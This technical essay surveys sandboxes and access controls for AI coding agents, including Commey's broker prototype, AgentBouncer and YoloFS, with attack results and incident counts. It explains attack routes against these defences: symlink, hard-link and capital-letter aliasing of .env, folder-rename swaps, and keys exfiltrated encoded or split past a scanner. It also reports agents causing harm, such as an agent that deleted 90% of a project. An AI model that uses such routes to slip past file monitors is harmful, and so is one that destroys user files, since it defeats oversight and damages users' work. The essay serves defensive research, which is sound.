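The harness has to decide what to leave out before the agent starts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that Docker and bubblewrap build the agent's view of the file system at launch, so changing the exposed paths means recreating the sandbox. Landlock has a similar drawback because a running process can add restrictions but can't remove them. An agent that needs another folder partway through may have to restart its command.

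A virtual machine goes further by adding a separate kernel. In the original Claude Cowork, Anthropic could make the shared folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. SharedRoot showed how much this design depends on sharing nothing else. Even when only that folder is shared, the machine can use every file in it, and a file it writes there can later run on the host.

The virtual machine also caused practical problems. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they broke when the virtual machine was updated and some needed to reach databases on the host. Companies then found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators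 retrieve event logs afterwards, but says this isn't equivalent to live monitoring.

### A broker that checks which file it opened

Commey combined several of these defences in a macOS prototype called Zero-Trust Agent Cells. He assumed that an attacker already controls the agent completely. The agent runs in a "cell", a sandbox in which it can load its own program, read its own key and contact one other program, the broker. It can't even open its own project files. To read a file, run a program or use the web, it has to send the broker a signed request.

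Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is a symlink to `.env`:

1. The broker verifies the signature, resolves the path to `.env` and records the file's device and inode numbers.
2. It compares the resolved path with its rules, ignoring letter case. Reading `.env` requires a person's approval by default, as does reading any file with more than one hard link.
3. It shows the reviewer a request to read `.env`, not `config.txt`. An approval works once, for that request and that file, and expires after ten minutes.
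4. It opens the resolved path one element at a time, refusing symlinks, and confirms that it has reached the recorded inode. If not, the read fails.

To write a file, the broker creates a temporary file in the folder it has reached and renames it over the target. If someone has put a symlink at the target's path in the meantime, the new file replaces the link.

The broker runs programs under a Seatbelt profile that it generates from the same rules. These programs can't ask for approval, so the profile denies everything that the broker would hold for a person to approve. They also can't use the network. They can't start other programs either, which prevents a script from leaving a process running that swaps folders during a later request.

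Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against the prototype, each with a check for whether the attack had succeeded, such as a secret appearing in a server's log. He compared the prototype with an allowlist of relative paths, Git commands and network hosts. A third setup added a sandbox like those in current coding agents. The sandbox let commands read the whole disk but write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and it blocked network access.

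| Attacks that succeeded | Number tried | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker and cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0, with 5 held for review |
| Handoff | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0, with 5 held for review |
| All seven categories | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2, with 14 held for review |

All 74 attacks succeeded without a defence. The command sandbox made no difference to handoffs, which take effect outside it.

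Four of the five held file-system attacks were attempts to read `.env` using its own name, a symlink, a hard link and its name in capital letters. Nobody answered the held requests in these tests, so they count as neither successes nor blocked attacks. In practice the result would depend on the reviewer, and approval fatigue could affect these prompts too. Commey's prompts name the real file, which should help, but he didn't study how people respond to them.

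The two successful attacks sent an access key to an approved server, once encoded and once split into two halves. The broker scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, but it missed the key both times. It had identified the server correctly in both cases, so identifying objects better would not have stopped the attacks.

Commey also removed defences to see which ones mattered. Without the cell, all ten attacks in which the agent bypassed the broker succeeded. Without path resolution, five more attacks succeeded, including the symlink and hard-link reads of `.env`. Removing only the step-by-step opening made no difference, because the ban on new processes also stopped the folder swap. With both removed, the swap worked in all ten trials.

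The prototype also blocked some normal work. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, while both weaker setups completed all 46. It finished only four of seven longer workflows. The failures involved creating a Python virtual environment, running a build that starts other programs, and using Git's option to commit all changes to tracked files. The build failure is the most serious, since few projects can be built without starting other programs. Commey suggests that a Linux version could allow such builds with a kernel feature that ends all of a command's child processes when the command ends.

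Speed is less of a problem. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker writes a record to disk so that no one can replay the request. Programs take between 8.5 and 18.4 milliseconds longer than they would without the system. People would hardly notice this delay beside the time a model needs to produce a tool call. But the broker handles one request at a time, so a long test run for one agent delays any others.

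### The same mistake, seven times

Commey found eight flaws in his own system while building the attacks and reviewing his code. Seven were gaps between a name and an object, the mistake the system was meant to prevent.

In one case, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a symlink. The agent could then point the link at `.env` and reuse the approval, because it covered only the text of the request. In another case, the rules protected everything inside the `.github` folder, but a script could prepare files in a different folder and then rename that folder to `.github`. The broker held direct reads of files with several hard links, but a program it started could read them freely because the program's sandbox checked names. The broker now refuses to start any program if the workspace contains a file with several hard links.

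Commey fixed all eight flaws and notes that the seven name/object gaps were in checks he had treated as internal. The rules for requests from the agent were strict, but one part of the system trusted a name it received from another part. He also says that extending the attack suite kept revealing new aliases. The result of two successes in 74 therefore covers only the attacks he had thought of by then, and is not an estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

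The study has other limits. One person designed both the system and the attacks. The attacks were scripts, which test enforcement fairly but don't show what agents would try. Commey tested one small Python project on one Mac and didn't connect a real coding agent. His command sandbox imitated commercial ones. He also replayed ten published incidents, of which the broker blocked seven and held three, but the replays reproduced the incidents' mechanisms without the affected products. The system has no Linux version, partly because Landlock can't express the rules that exclude files. The guarantees also assume that nothing outside the system changes the workspace during a request, but a developer's editor might.

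### Letting a model judge each access

Any fixed rule has trouble with an access that is right for one task and wrong for another. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model for these decisions. It intercepts a program's system calls before the kernel carries them out and allows routine ones, such as those that load shared libraries, if they match a list of 60 patterns. For the rest, it uses the model to assess whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. For example, an agent told to add a folder to the `PATH` variable may change the shell's startup file, but one updating a README may not.

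Joos and Pradel combined 340 attacks with ordinary programming tasks. Without supervision, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 10.59% under AgentBouncer. In runs without an attack, AgentBouncer caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail, and the agent solved about as many tasks as it did unsupervised. Supervision added only $0.0036 per task, but it also added 47 seconds to tasks that had taken about a minute. The delay would have been far longer without the list and stored decisions, which left the model to judge about 8 of 28,000 system calls per task.

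When the researchers removed the model and refused everything not on the list, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks, down from 72.94%. This is weaker evidence than it looks for their claim that fixed policies can't handle open-ended work, because the list didn't let the agent write to its own project, which almost any workspace rule would allow. A fairer test would have added that permission.

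Most of the successful attacks involved an access that looked harmless by itself, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The model also has no access to what a program writes, which is why five of 20 attempts to put malicious code in a shell startup file succeeded. Attacks that planted text in the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the others. Reused decisions can also be wrong. After the model allowed one harmless read in the system folder `/sys`, it extended the permission to the whole folder, and a later attack used that permission.

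The 10.59% can't be compared with Commey's result, because the attacks were different and Commey's total leaves out requests held for review. The two systems also do different jobs. Commey's broker makes sure it acts on the file it approved, while AgentBouncer assesses whether opening a file makes sense for the task. AgentBouncer identifies files by path and lets the kernel open them after the decision, so Garfinkel's warnings about sandboxes that intercept system calls may apply to it. A system could use both methods, with the model assessing a file that the broker has identified.

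### Broken links, blocked tools and disabled sandboxes

Strict file checks can break projects that have nothing wrong with them. The *openat2* manual advises developers to make the refusal of symlinks optional unless they need it for security, because people use symlinks widely. If a system update replaces a folder with a symlink, a program that refuses all symlinks stops working. The manual gives the same advice about bind mounts. Commey's rule on hard links has the same problem. Git creates hard links when a user clones a repository from the same disk, and some package managers use them to save space, so his broker would refuse to run anything in those projects.

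Zhong and colleagues gave several agents 112 simple file tasks each, 22 of which used a symlink from the project to something outside it. Codex completed all the symlink tasks, Claude Code 95%, GitHub Copilot 86% and Gemini CLI 63%. Gemini CLI also needed an average of 4.2 user responses per symlink task, compared with 1.3 for tasks inside the project. Most of its failures came from a policy that blocks paths outside the project. That policy makes sense for someone who wants a firm boundary, but here it blocked files the user had asked for.

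The same researchers studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't led to known harm. A report could have several causes, including these:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| A fixed policy that was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| A user who had approved all actions in advance | 80 |
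| A shell command that avoided the rules on file tools | 77 |
| A sandbox that blocked legitimate work or left accessible files unprotected | 41 |

Sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox, and after repeated offers some users turned the sandbox off altogether. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

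These reports can't show how common such problems are, because most came from GitHub issues, and users whose sandbox works have little reason to file one. An AI agent also did much of the initial labelling, though the researchers reviewed its work. Boundary-Bench gives a more controlled measure of the drawbacks. Every agent it tested did worse and cost more under the strictest policy.

The harm often occurred where a workspace boundary offers no protection. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved files outside the project. Most of the others presumably damaged the project itself, where a coding agent needs permission to write and can delete the wrong source file without using an alias or breaking a path rule.

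Zhong and colleagues therefore propose making changes reversible instead of forbidding every bad one in advance. YoloFS, their Linux file system, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier state. In eight of 11 tasks where a routine command secretly did damage, Claude Code noticed and undid it. It accepted the changes in the other three, but the user could still reject them.

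Reading a secret can't be undone, so when a program tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user about that path. The user doesn't have to guess what a command will open, and the answer applies to any command that later tries to open the same path. On the 112 file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, with almost the same success rate. But these rules also attach to paths, so a hard link may still need its own rule. Users also have to install a new file system in the Linux kernel, which is a lot more to ask than changing a setting in the harness.
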